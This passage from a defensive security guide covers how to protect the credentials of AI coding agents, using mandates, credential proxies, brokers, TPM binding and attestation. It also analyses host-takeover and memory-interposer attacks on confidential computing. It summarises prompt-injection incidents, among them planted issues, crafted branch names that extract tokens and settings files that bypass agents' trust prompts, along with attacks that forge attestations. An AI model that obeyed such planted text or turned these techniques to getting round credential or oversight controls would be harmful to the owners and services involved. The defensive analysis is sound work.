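The agent cannot use a key until the approver signs a mandate, which states what the agent may do with the key. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum assurance level and an expiry time. For the agent service, it might allow pushing branches to two named repositories for the next eight hours and require fresh approval to publish a package. The approver's passkey signs a hash of the mandate as if it were a login challenge, so existing passkeys work unchanged. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent's mandate must be narrower than the first's.

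### A routine call and a risky one

Suppose the agent service has fixed a bug and wants to push the fix to the code host. The mandate allows this, so nobody has to approve it:

1. The agent asks the runtime to push the branch.
2. The runtime connects to the code host, which sends a fresh challenge.
3. The runtime gives the authenticator the challenge, the host's name and the requested action.
4. The authenticator checks that the request comes from a process it launched or a descendant of one. It also checks that the mandate is in date and covers this service and action.
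5. The secure hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the host's name, the action, a hash of the mandate and a counter that rises with every signature.
6. The code host checks the signature and each of these values. A counter that has not risen suggests that somebody has cloned the key, so the host revokes it.
7. The code host issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP, and the runtime uses it to push the branch.

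Publishing a package starts the same way, but at step 4 the authenticator finds that the mandate requires approval and sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone. If the approver agrees, their passkey signs a hash of the statement from step 5, and the registry checks both signatures. The hash covers the challenge and the counter, so the approval works only once.

The approval covers only what the summary specifies. If the summary gives the package's name and version but not a hash of the file, a malicious script on machine A could swap the file after approval.

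The process check in step 4 has a similar gap. It should stop a worm that another program started on machine A. But if the agent installs a malicious package, the install script runs as a descendant process of the agent and may pass the check. The mandate and the approvals then have to limit the damage.

With a TPM key, DPoP is fast enough for pushing code but too slow for the agent service's constant calls to the model server.

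### Five incidents

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained two. In the contained cases, the attacker can still steer the agent, but only within the mandate. The last column adds what each verdict depends on.

| Incident | Verdict | Ganesan's reason | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted GitHub issue, 2025 | Contained | The mandate limits the agent to named repositories | The mandate does not cover both the private repositories and a public one |
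| Comment and Control, 2026 | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets | The owner has moved every secret out, including those the agent's tools use |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Contained | The authenticator enforces the policy, so files in a repository cannot switch it off | The attacker cannot take over the authenticator too |
| Nx s1ngularity, 2025 | Blocked | The disk holds no credentials to steal | The developer's own tokens are gone as well |
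| Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026 | Blocked | Each publication needs approval, and the keys do not work elsewhere | The approver rejects releases they did not expect |

In the coding-agent exploits, attackers used crafted branch names to extract tokens and put settings files in repositories to bypass the agents' trust prompts.

These verdicts are judgments based on incident reports, not test results. Nobody has built the full design or measured its speed, and Ganesan has yet to check the protocol with formal methods. "Blocked" overstates the result for the Nx attack, because much of what the malware took was unrelated to agents, and a developer who moved only the agent's keys into hardware would still have lost it.

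Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, so the process check is ordinary software that an administrator can defeat. Ganesan also acknowledges that people may approve requests without reading them. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an attacker can cause this by generating more requests than reviewers can keep up with. The owner should therefore require approval only for rare and serious actions. Someone who gets two requests a day to publish a package is more likely to read them than someone who gets 200 to push a branch.

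### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

A credential proxy is a simpler choice that already works with most services. Anthropic recommends one for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent runs in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, and sends requests without credentials. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination against a list, adds the credential, forwards the request and logs it.

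*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, puts the proxy in its own container beside each agent. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, where the proxy adds the API key and limits the rate and size of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot read the key.

The proxy cannot add a key to a request that is already encrypted when it arrives. A setting in Claude Code sends its model requests to the proxy in readable form, but requests to a code host or package registry are usually encrypted before they reach it. For those, the agent can call a tool that asks a program outside the sandbox to make the request, or the owner can install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that the proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic also has to rely on the hostname that the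 agent's software supplies, which malicious code may be able to fake.

Hiding the credential does not limit what the agent can do with it. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, offers a sandbox with a proxy that adds the developer's GitHub token to outgoing requests. The agent never has the token in plaintext but can use it to open pull requests and post comments. If the token covers private repositories, an attack like the planted GitHub issue of 2025 would still work.

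*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) limits what an agent can do with a key by using a broker, a local program that carries out approved actions for the agent. A permission might allow one kind of request to one path on one host, with a body in an approved format. For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, the broker checks the command against a template, confirms the remote machine's key and runs the command.

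Jin and colleagues considered letting the agent request SSH signatures instead, but rejected the idea because the resulting access is hard to limit. Each signature from Ganesan's authenticator names the action, but this helps only if the service checks that name. A broker can restrict the agent even when the service does not support mandates. CapSeal's threat model assumes that the attacker is not an administrator and leaves out hardware attestation.

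On machine A, the owner can combine a broker with a hardware-bound key. The broker runs under its own account, and only that account can use the TPM. It opens the mTLS connections to machine B and sends the agent's approved requests over them. An attacker who uses planted text or a malicious package can then trigger approved actions through the broker but cannot request signatures from the TPM. For outside services that accept only an API key, the broker must still hold a bearer credential, which an administrator of machine A could copy.

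### One identity per agent

A platform can also give every agent its own identity, as Google's Agent Identity does. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that issues each agent a certificate when it starts. A gateway reads the agent's identity from the mTLS connection and passes it on with the request. Rules limit each agent to the services it needs. MCP servers run in separate containers, and the platform gives a secret only to the container that uses it.

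This option takes the least work for the owner because the platform issues the certificates. It also shows which agent made a call, which a shared API key cannot do. But it controls individual actions only if the rules do, and the private key may be in a file that the agent can read.

The three approaches work together. A sensible start is one identity per agent, with a broker for any service where a mistaken call would cause serious harm. Mandates signed by a person are worth adding once somebody has built and tested them.

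### What the IETF drafts say about hardware

The main standards effort treats hardware as optional. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes engineers from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, regard an agent as a workload, like any other running program. They want each agent to have exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials, and they call static API keys an "antipattern". They write that keeping private keys in a TPM or similar hardware reduces the risk of theft but is "not required for interoperability".

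They are stricter about the model, which must not have access to any credential. They also say a click in the agent's own window is not enough to authorize a sensitive action. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, must record the approval in a grant that others can verify. It can get the approval by sending a notification to the user's phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for this is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep pace with autonomous agents.

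By September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group version, according to Kasselman and colleagues' status page. Adoption means the group will work on the document, but it doesn't imply agreement on the contents.

Individual drafts require more from hardware. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes a hardware-bound key that works only while the machine meets set conditions, like a TPM key with a register policy. Nobody can copy the key, so its owner would not need to replace it regularly to limit theft. If the machine stops meeting the conditions, the next signature fails, but already open connections continue.

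The proposal suits long-running agents on stable machines. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues exclude programs that constantly start and stop, because waiting for a hardware signature on each connection would be too slow. They also warn that a snapshot of a virtual machine can include its virtual TPM and therefore the key. They state that the key identifies the caller but does not establish whether the call is allowed.

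*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) goes furthest, proposing a public registry in which each hardware device supports at most one identity. Creating 1,000 fake agents with hardware-backed identities would therefore mean buying 1,000 devices. Agents without hardware could join at a lower level of trust. The limit could help a public service that deals with strangers' agents. Inside a company, the issuer already decides how many identities exist, and the limit would prevent 20 agents on a machine with one TPM from each having a hardware-backed identity.

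### Hardware or narrower permissions

Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with the weights of an agent's model can run many copies of the agent at once, and that only hardware binding can enforce a limit of one instance. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that attestation can reveal when an agent with a valid credential is running altered code.

Others consider excessive permissions the larger problem. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents that pass along one broad token, or use a shared one, for every service they call. It recommends exchanging the token at each step for one that names a single receiver, has fewer permissions and expires sooner. The new token also records the user and the agent acting for them. Red Hat also recommends workload attestation as a supplement to these narrower tokens.

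Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, estimated how much a credential proxy reduces different threats. They multiplied likelihood by impact, for a maximum score of 25:

| Threat | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Finding a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
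| Planted instructions | 25 | 12 |
| Excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |

The scores are judgments by the team, which works for the proxy's maker, Corvic AI. But a vendor has little reason to understate its product's benefits, so the small improvement for excessive permissions is believable. A hardware-bound key would have the same limitation, because it also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

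Narrowing an agent's permissions should come before binding its key to hardware. Narrow permissions help whether an attacker steals the credential or steers the agent, while hardware binding helps only with theft. An agent that can read every repository can leak all of them even if its key is in a TPM. Limiting it to one repository keeps the damage small, even if its key is in a file. Kurtz and Krawiecka, who favor attestation, also schedule it after taking inventory of agents and removing static keys. They accept that attestation can verify an agent's code but not predict what the agent will do.

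Permissions also have limits. Kurtz and Krawiecka give the example of an agent with permission to send email, which covers both a harmless message and one that sends financial projections to an outsider. Some agents need powerful permissions to be useful, such as the right to publish a package. Their keys should go into hardware first, because a stolen copy would do the most harm.

### Testing the agent

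To test the setup, the engineer tells the agent to reveal its credential, then to call an unapproved service. Both attempts should fail, but a refusal by the model is not enough, because the next bug report may contain a more persuasive request. The engineer should therefore also have the agent run a script that makes the same attempts directly.

Kenney and colleagues' September 2026 test of Corvic's proxy is a good model for this test. From inside the sandbox, they searched the environment variables and 12 common file locations for credentials and found none. They then called three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. An authenticated call to GitHub worked, while OpenAI's API rejected a call because it had no credential. All 16 of their security checks gave the expected result.

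A separate connection, to an economic data service, failed because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request. No credential leaked. The test below starts with an approved call to catch this kind of failure.

| What the agent's script does | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an approved call | The call succeeds | The setup is broken, so later refusals prove nothing |
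| Searches variables, files and its own memory for credentials | It finds nothing that works on another machine | Planted text or a malicious package could steal the credential |
| Calls an unapproved service | The connection fails, and the log gives the reason | The agent can send data to strangers |
| Asks an approved service for an unapproved action | The broker or the service refuses | The agent's permissions are too broad |
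| Calls an approved address that redirects to an unapproved one | The credential does not follow | An attacker could collect the credential through a redirect |

Corvic's sandbox would not have passed the third test, since the script could reach the echo services. No credential reached them, but a steered agent could have sent them private data. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects. To run the third test safely, the engineer should use an echo service on the company's own network and leave it off the approved list.

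## What an attacker who controls the host can still do

The owner of machine A can restrict use of the TPM to the broker's account. But an attacker who administers A can run code under any account, including the broker's, and the TPM will sign what that code sends. Hardware can prevent a key from being extracted, but it cannot distinguish an honest signing request from an attacker's request sent through the same interface.

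W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft standard that ties browser logins to a hardware-bound key, acknowledges that while malware is on the device, any program running as the user can probably still get signatures. But the malware has to act from the victim's device, where it is easier to detect. Google made the scheme available to Windows users in Chrome 146 (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, *Protecting cookies with device bound session credentials*, 2026).

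The attacker may not need a signature. If the agent service on machine A already has 20 mTLS connections open to machine B, an attacker with administrator access to A can send requests over them.

### The TROOPERS tests

Syynimaa, who works for Microsoft's security research group, tested the limit on Windows and presented the results at the TROOPERS security conference in 2026. A Windows machine that belongs to an organization holds a long-lived login token and a session key, and it uses the two together to get access tokens from Entra ID. Syynimaa asked whether an attacker on the machine could export the session key from the TPM. He made four attempts:

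| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the session key out of the TPM | Failed, because the key carried no permission for copying |
| Copy a separate key that he had created with that permission | Succeeded |
| Add the permission to the session key | Failed the TPM's integrity check |
| Decrypt the session key's protected form with another key in the TPM | Failed, because the TPM restricts what that key may decrypt |

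The session key lacked both attributes that tie a key to one TPM or one parent, so its protection against copying depended on the missing permission. The successful copy of the other key shows that this permission determined whether a key could be copied.

An attacker on the machine could still use the session key there to request access tokens, or use another TPM key to obtain a new login token and session key. Three failed attempts to extract the session key support the usual claim that a TPM keeps its keys on the machine, though they don't rule out another method, such as exploiting a firmware flaw. If an access token obtained with the key is a bearer token, the attacker may be able to copy it and use it from another machine.

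### Why attestation may miss the takeover

Suppose machine A boots the approved image at 3:00. At 10:00, an attacker sends the agent service a document that exploits a flaw in its file parser, and the attacker's code starts running in the service's memory. The exploit doesn't change the measurements taken at boot. If the verifier requests a quote at 10:05, the TPM signs them together with a fresh nonce, and machine A passes attestation.

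Fedorkow and colleagues say the goal of attestation is to provide assurance that software was authentic when the device started. They exclude continuous attestation of running memory from their guide.

IMA, Linux's optional measurement feature, extends the record to programs that start later. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, used it to check Linux gaming computers for cheating before they join an online game. Their attacker administers the computer, as in the example here. They tried six attacks:

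| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the game's program file and restart the game | Blocked after 15.0 seconds |
| Edit the measurement log | Blocked after 15.1 seconds |
| Replay an old attestation report | Blocked after 0.1 seconds |
| Use a simulated TPM | Blocked after 15.3 seconds |
| Change the memory of the running game | Not detected |
| Add code to the running game's memory | Not detected |

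Gedela and Yaswanth predicted the last two results, because IMA hashes a file when a program loads it and does not inspect the program's memory afterwards. They report catching all 500 tampered sessions in a separate test, but those contained only the kinds of tampering the system was built to catch.

Repeating the attestation helps when the attacker runs a new program, such as one to survive a restart, because IMA records the program in a log that the attacker cannot edit undetected. In Gedela and Yaswanth's system, a repeat check took about three seconds. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a version for rented servers that could detect a violation from the measurements and quote in under a second. The system could then cut the server off by revoking its network or disk encryption keys. If a verifier checked machine A every minute, an unapproved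 program could run for about a minute before the machine was cut off. An attacker might block the checks, so the verifier should treat a missing reply as a failure.

Memory is the largest gap, but there are others. Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that the IMA log does not guarantee a file's current state. If an agent is written in Python, a rule that measures only executed programs could record the interpreter and miss the script. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that IMA and its extensions also depend on a correct kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can undermine later measurements.

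*PRA-TLS* cites an experimental study of Keylime that found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. The study also found that unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. Having the owner's software generate policies for each update reduces both problems. Without these policies, staff may get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss a real one.

### What a confidential VM changes

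A confidential VM can isolate the agent service's private keys and signing operations from the host's administrator, as IETF's *TWI Reference Architecture* (2025) describes for workload identity.

The service still accepts the malicious document, because documents are its ordinary input. The attacker's code then runs inside the VM and can read whatever the service can read, including a private key in memory. The attestation report does not change, because it covers the VM's starting contents. An attacker who gains administrator rights inside the VM can therefore pass attestation again and collect any secret that a key service releases to that VM.

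The attacker can also request an attestation report containing the hash of their own public key, since software in the VM chooses that field. The issuer would see approved measurements and a matching key, and could certify a key whose private half the attacker keeps elsewhere. Moving the real service key into an attached HSM does not prevent this by itself. The issuer also has to require the HSM's own attestation of the key and refuse any key supported only by the VM's report.

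### Forty minutes on machine A

Suppose an attacker gains administrator control of machine A at 10:00, and the owner takes the machine offline at 10:40. During those 40 minutes, the attacker can make any call the agent service is allowed to make, wherever its key is stored. At 1,000 calls a second, that is 2.4 million calls. The choice of credential determines what the attacker can do after 10:40.

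The attacker can copy a key stored in a file, along with its 24-hour certificate. If they renew the certificate just before 10:40, they can keep access until about 10:40 the next day. If the issuer requires only the current certificate and key for renewal, the attacker can keep renewing from another machine until someone revokes the identity.

If the key is hardware-bound and bearer tokens last ten minutes, an attacker who leaves the host at 10:40 can take the most recent token and use it until 10:50 at the latest. Collecting more tokens beforehand does not extend that time.

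With key-bound tokens over mTLS, the attacker needs a signature from A's TPM for each new connection. The signature covers a fresh value from the other side, so nobody can prepare it in advance. Access ends at 10:40 unless the attacker can use TLS session resumption, which lets a client reconnect with a saved ticket and its secret, without signing again. The receiver may treat the new connection as if the client had presented its certificate. In TLS 1.3 a ticket can last up to seven days, and an attacker who copies the ticket and secret from A's memory might be able to reconnect from elsewhere. Machine B and the issuer should therefore disable session resumption for hardware-bound callers.

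DPoP adds the possibility of signing proofs in advance. The table compares all these cases, assuming that session resumption is off:

| Credentials on machine A | What the attacker takes | Latest time it works |
|---|---|---|
| File key, 24-hour certificate | Key and certificate | 10:40 the next day, or later with renewals |
| Hardware-bound key, 10-minute bearer tokens | A token | 10:50 |
| Hardware-bound key, key-bound tokens over mTLS | A token that doesn't work alone | 10:40 |
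| Hardware-bound key, one-hour DPoP tokens, no server nonces | A token and proofs signed in advance | 11:40 |
| Hardware-bound key, one-hour DPoP tokens, five-minute server nonces | A token and proofs signed with the latest nonce | 10:45 |

These times cover only the agent service's existing key. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker with administrator access to one machine in a cluster could impersonate other services on that machine and collect their SPIFFE identities. The group has not seen this in a real attack. If A runs other services with SPIRE's default one-hour certificates, the attacker could leave with keys and certificates that work until 11:40. The owner therefore has to consider every service on the machine.

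### Proofs signed in advance

In DPoP, the caller writes the signing time into each proof, so an attacker on the caller's machine can sign proofs with future times and use them later from another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on a machine outside the bank's controls. The receiver can then confirm only that the caller has a proof, not that it has the key.

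Each proof for a call to B contains a hash of the access token, so the attacker needs the token before signing, and the proofs become useless when the token expires. Suppose the attacker gets a one-hour token at 10:35 and signs proofs until 10:40. At 341 milliseconds per signature, a TPM can produce about 880. If B accepts each proof only once, the attacker can make about 16 calls a minute until 11:35. If B doesn't track used proofs and accepts each for a minute, continuous access to one address takes 55 proofs, which can be signed in 19 seconds.

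B can defend against this by supplying a nonce that callers must include in their proofs. An attacker at 10:39 cannot sign a nonce that B will first send at 10:50. If nonces last five minutes, the last one the attacker saw expires by 10:45. Once B has given a caller a nonce, it must refuse proofs without one, or the attacker can leave it out.

A message on an IETF mailing list (2021) explains why the option exists. Microsoft's identity team already used server-supplied values with an older scheme, and according to the message, DPoP without them would not stop attacks on Microsoft's systems. The finished standard still leaves them optional, so an owner has to check that B requires them. For receivers that don't require them, Fett and colleagues recommend short-lived access tokens. With ten-minute tokens, the proofs in this example would stop working by 10:50.

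The attacker may also have a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens. They might use it to get an access token after 10:40, with proofs they signed in advance for the issuer. But they could not have signed proofs in advance for using that access token, because they did not know its hash. B would refuse the token unless B also accepted it as a bearer token.

### Keys enrolled during the takeover

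An attacker who enrols a new key while controlling the host may keep access long after every old token has expired. W3C's draft says its protocol cannot prevent a similar attack in browsers, in which malware that controls the browser during registration ties the session to a key outside a TPM, or to a TPM that the attacker controls permanently.

For machine A, the result depends on what the issuer requires:

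| What the issuer accepts as proof | Where the attacker can keep the new key |
|---|---|
| A's existing certificate | In a file on any machine |
| Attestation from any genuine TPM | In a TPM the attacker owns |
| Attestation from the TPM that the inventory lists for A | Only in A's TPM |

The last policy ends remote access when A goes offline, but it can leave an extra valid key in A's TPM that the attacker could use after getting back in. The issuer should therefore also refuse a new key unless the owner's deployment system, running elsewhere, has announced the change.

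W3C uses a related defence when one website handles the login for another. The second site accepts only a session key that the login site has already registered. If that registration happened before the malware arrived, the malware cannot substitute its own key. The issuer gets the same protection by binding tokens only to the key it recorded when A first enrolled.

KeyGuard complicates this because its keys do not survive a reboot, so the issuer regularly receives new keys from healthy machines. The issuer can compare each new enrolment with restart and deployment records, but an attacker who administers A can also restart it. A rule that automatically accepts one new key after every restart therefore needs to require fresh attestation of that key.

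### Limiting use in place

The attacker in the example administers machine A, so they can remove any limit that only A's software enforces. Some of the measures below take away something the attacker can do, while others only slow it down.

| Measure | Effect on an attacker who administers A |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Remove every call outside the permissions |
| Limits on signatures or calls | Slow the attacker down |
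| A separate signing process | Does little, but can stop an ordinary user from signing |
| Server-supplied fresh values | Remove the ability to sign for later use |
| Revocation | Removes remaining access once receivers enforce it |
| Detection at the issuer | Removes nothing until somebody responds |

Narrow permissions limit the attacker most during the 40 minutes. If the agent service may call only the model server, an attacker who controls its key can't use it to get into the payroll database. The issuer and the receivers have to enforce these permissions, because an administrator on A can rewrite any policy stored there. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want a receiver to raise an alert immediately if a token's audience field, which names the intended receiver, is missing or incorrect. An attacker who tries A's tokens at several services would set off that alert.

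A signing limit works poorly with mTLS, because one signature opens a connection that can carry any number of calls. Machine A normally needs 20 signatures an hour, but a limit of 40 would still let an attacker send millions of requests over the open connections. B should instead limit how many calls each caller can make, or how many tokens the model generates for each caller. With DPoP, every call needs a signature, so a limit on signatures also limits calls.

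An attacker can also flood the TPM with requests. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* notes that programs share the TPM and that too many requests may exceed its rate limits. Chrome may then fall back to a long-lived cookie if the website still provides one. A service should not have such a fallback, because an attacker could trigger it deliberately and then steal the bearer credential.

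A separate signing process, such as the broker, protects better against an ordinary user than against an administrator, who can defeat its checks. Requiring approval on another device for rare actions still adds an obstacle, but an administrator who controls the signing process might send the approver a misleading summary.

Ganesan's authenticator would keep a signed record of each action, linked to the previous record by a hash. Each signature it sends to a service would include the latest hash, so an administrator who later deletes records from A cannot delete the hashes that services already hold. The authenticator would also send a signed message at regular intervals, so a missing message would reveal that it had stopped. These features make tampering visible but do not show who caused a call, so the attacker's permitted calls could appear in the record as the agent's own.

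Revocation depends on the receivers, many of which check a token's signature and expiry without asking the issuer. They keep accepting the token after the issuer has withdrawn the caller's access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore say that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible. They recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, and they point to two draft standards for faster revocation. Revoking a certificate may also leave existing connections open, so B needs a way to close them.

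Ganesan proposes using Shared Signals, a standard for sending security events between services, so that revocation at the identity provider destroys the agent's keys. Software on a host the attacker controls might ignore the instruction to destroy them, so the services that receive the agent's calls should get the signal too.

Detecting the attacker is harder when the calls come from A. Location checks can catch a stolen token used in another country, but here the machine, network address and key are all correct. The issuer has to look for unusual behaviour, such as token requests when the agent has no work, requests for receivers it rarely uses, or a new key outside a planned deployment. Syynimaa recommends monitoring access to key material on the device as well as login events at Entra ID. An administrator may be able to switch off the monitoring on the device, so the issuer's logs matter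 more.

### Recovering the machine

When the owner discovers the takeover at 10:40, removing the attacker's program is only part of the work. A safe order is:

1. The issuer stops issuing credentials to every service on A and refuses new keys from it.
2. Machine B and the other receivers close A's open connections, reject its resumption tickets and, where they can, reject its outstanding tokens. Elsewhere, the owner has to wait for the tokens to expire.
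3. The owner uses the issuer's logs to find every key, certificate and permission granted to A since it was last known to be clean, and revokes them. If nobody knows when the takeover began, the search has to go back further than 10:00.
4. The owner replaces every secret that A's administrator could read, including API keys for outside services and private keys in memory.
5. Investigators save A's memory and disk. The owner then rebuilds A from an approved image that fixes the flaw.
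6. Machine A attests, enrols a new service key and starts work again.

A restart removes code that exists only in memory, but the same document could exploit the same flaw again if the owner restores the old image. Fresh boot measurements show that A started the corrected version.

The attacker could not copy the old TPM key, so replacing it is mainly a precaution, though a new key also makes later calls easy to distinguish from earlier ones. Replacing the key does not invalidate DPoP proofs signed with the old one, because B checks those proofs against the key in the old token. The owner still has to revoke that token or let it expire.

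### Testing what remains

The engineer can rehearse the takeover on a test machine that follows the same policies as A. With administrator access, the engineer makes an approved call, which should succeed, and then a forbidden one, which B should refuse. The engineer then collects the credentials an attacker could take, including tokens, readable keys, resumption tickets and, for DPoP, a few proofs dated in the future. A request to certify a new software key should fail.

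The engineer then takes the test machine offline, without revoking anything, and uses machine C to keep trying the collected credentials until none of them works. A key-bound token over mTLS should fail at once, a ten-minute bearer token within ten minutes, and a DPoP proof when its nonce expires. If a credential still works after the expected time, the engineer needs to find out whether B is ignoring an expiry time, accepting a resumed connection or skipping the nonce check.

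In a second run, the engineer follows the recovery steps and measures how long each receiver takes to refuse the test machine's credentials. Any receiver that keeps accepting them until they expire needs shorter token lifetimes or faster revocation updates.

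## Physical access and forged attestations

On some processors, an attacker who can open a server's case can extract the attestation key, which signs the evidence about what a confidential VM is running. A copy of that key works on any computer, so the attacker can still use it after the owner takes the server offline. An attacker who took over the server through the network would lose most of their access at that point.

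An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge the evidence that other keys depend on, whereas a stolen service key only lets them impersonate one service. Suppose the model's owner releases the key for the weights to any server that runs the approved image on a genuine Intel processor. The attacker buys such a server and extracts its attestation key. They then write a report containing the approved measurements, the verifier's nonce and their own public key, and sign it with the extracted key. The signature is valid, the signing key is certified by Intel, and every other check passes. The key service sends the attacker the key for the weights, although the approved image never ran and the attacker never touched machine B. The owner cannot revoke copied weights afterwards, as they could a token.

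### Three attacks in autumn 2025

Researchers published three attacks of this kind within a month. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory. Intel's SGX isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | September 30 | September 30 | October 28 |
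| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access | Direct access to the hardware | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to the hardware and control of the operating system |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | An Intel attestation key | The ability to read and change protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM |

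*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The essay was written by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses this technology. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received a secret that the network gives only to attested machines.

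Battering RAM changes what the processor reads, while the other two attacks only observe. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM team work, says the attack leaves no trace. Intel (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could use either WireTap or Battering RAM against SGX attestation keys.

TEE.fail matters most for current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was "UpToDate", the best available. A verifier that refuses outdated firmware would therefore have accepted their forgeries. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, so it seemed impractical for most people. Intel, in its own *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 as affected.

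The same forgery defeated GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues took genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer and presented it as their own. Two AI applications, a notebook tool and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. NVIDIA's signature was valid, but the processor's evidence, which should have shown that the GPU belonged to a protected machine, was false.

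The published result on AMD is narrower, since the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM but not the key that signs AMD's reports. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's technologies keep their attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can access it.

### Why encrypted memory gives data away

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, and the result depends on three things:

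ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key and the address stay the same, so equal data at the same address always gives equal ciphertext. Suppose one location holds either "yes" or "no", and an observer sees the ciphertexts 7F, 7F and C2 there in turn. The observer learns that the value changed on the third write. If they also know that the first value was "yes", they can read every later value at that address without the key. A program that signs something uses its signing key in small pieces, each with few possible values, even though the whole key looks random.

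Deterministic encryption also does not guarantee freshness. If an attacker can restore old ciphertext to its original address, the processor will decrypt it without detecting that it is old, so the attacker can undo a change.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided both problems by varying the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this stronger protection in the server versions so that they could cover up to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

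### The makers' position

Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel points out that it stated the limits of this encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. It had already taken the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) on an attack that needs access to the motherboard.

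AMD does sometimes fix flaws it calls out of scope. In December 2025 it released updates for a flaw that let someone with physical access run code on the processor's security component, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The flaw was in the firmware, so an update could remove it.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use the products for purposes the makers exclude. The makers assume a guarded data center with a trustworthy operator, but many applications use confidential computing so that nobody has to trust the operator, and some accept machines from anyone, anywhere. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) adds that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the hardware.

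The makers published the limits, so a careful buyer could have known about them. But a customer who reads only that a confidential VM keeps data from the provider will reasonably assume that it also keeps data from the provider's technicians. Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google until 2025, describes a more modest goal in a remark quoted in the Ritual employee's essay: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze considers it a mistake to treat the host as fully untrusted.

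### New attacks in 2026

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, is the first attack that actively interferes with DDR5 memory. Its interposer board drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The attack works against Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and the server version of Intel SGX. The attacker must control the host's software and needs one brief visit to install the board, but can do everything else remotely. The board costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

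DDRop can forge an attestation without extracting any key. On an Intel machine, the researchers started their own confidential VM and replaced its recorded launch measurement with a trusted VM's. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

In 2025 Intel recommended a memory setting called cryptographic integrity, one of the few remedies it had offered, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The setting blocks DDRop from switching another customer's VM into debug mode and reading its memory, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement. It is still worth turning on, since it protects the VMs already on the machine.

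Two other attacks forge AMD evidence without physical access, so guards and locked racks do not help against them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read a confidential VM or produce valid reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret should be able to calculate the key for a newer firmware version too, which undermines the usual practice of refusing keys from old versions when AMD firmware is flawed. Owners of anything as valuable as model weights have good reason to leave Milan machines off the approved list.

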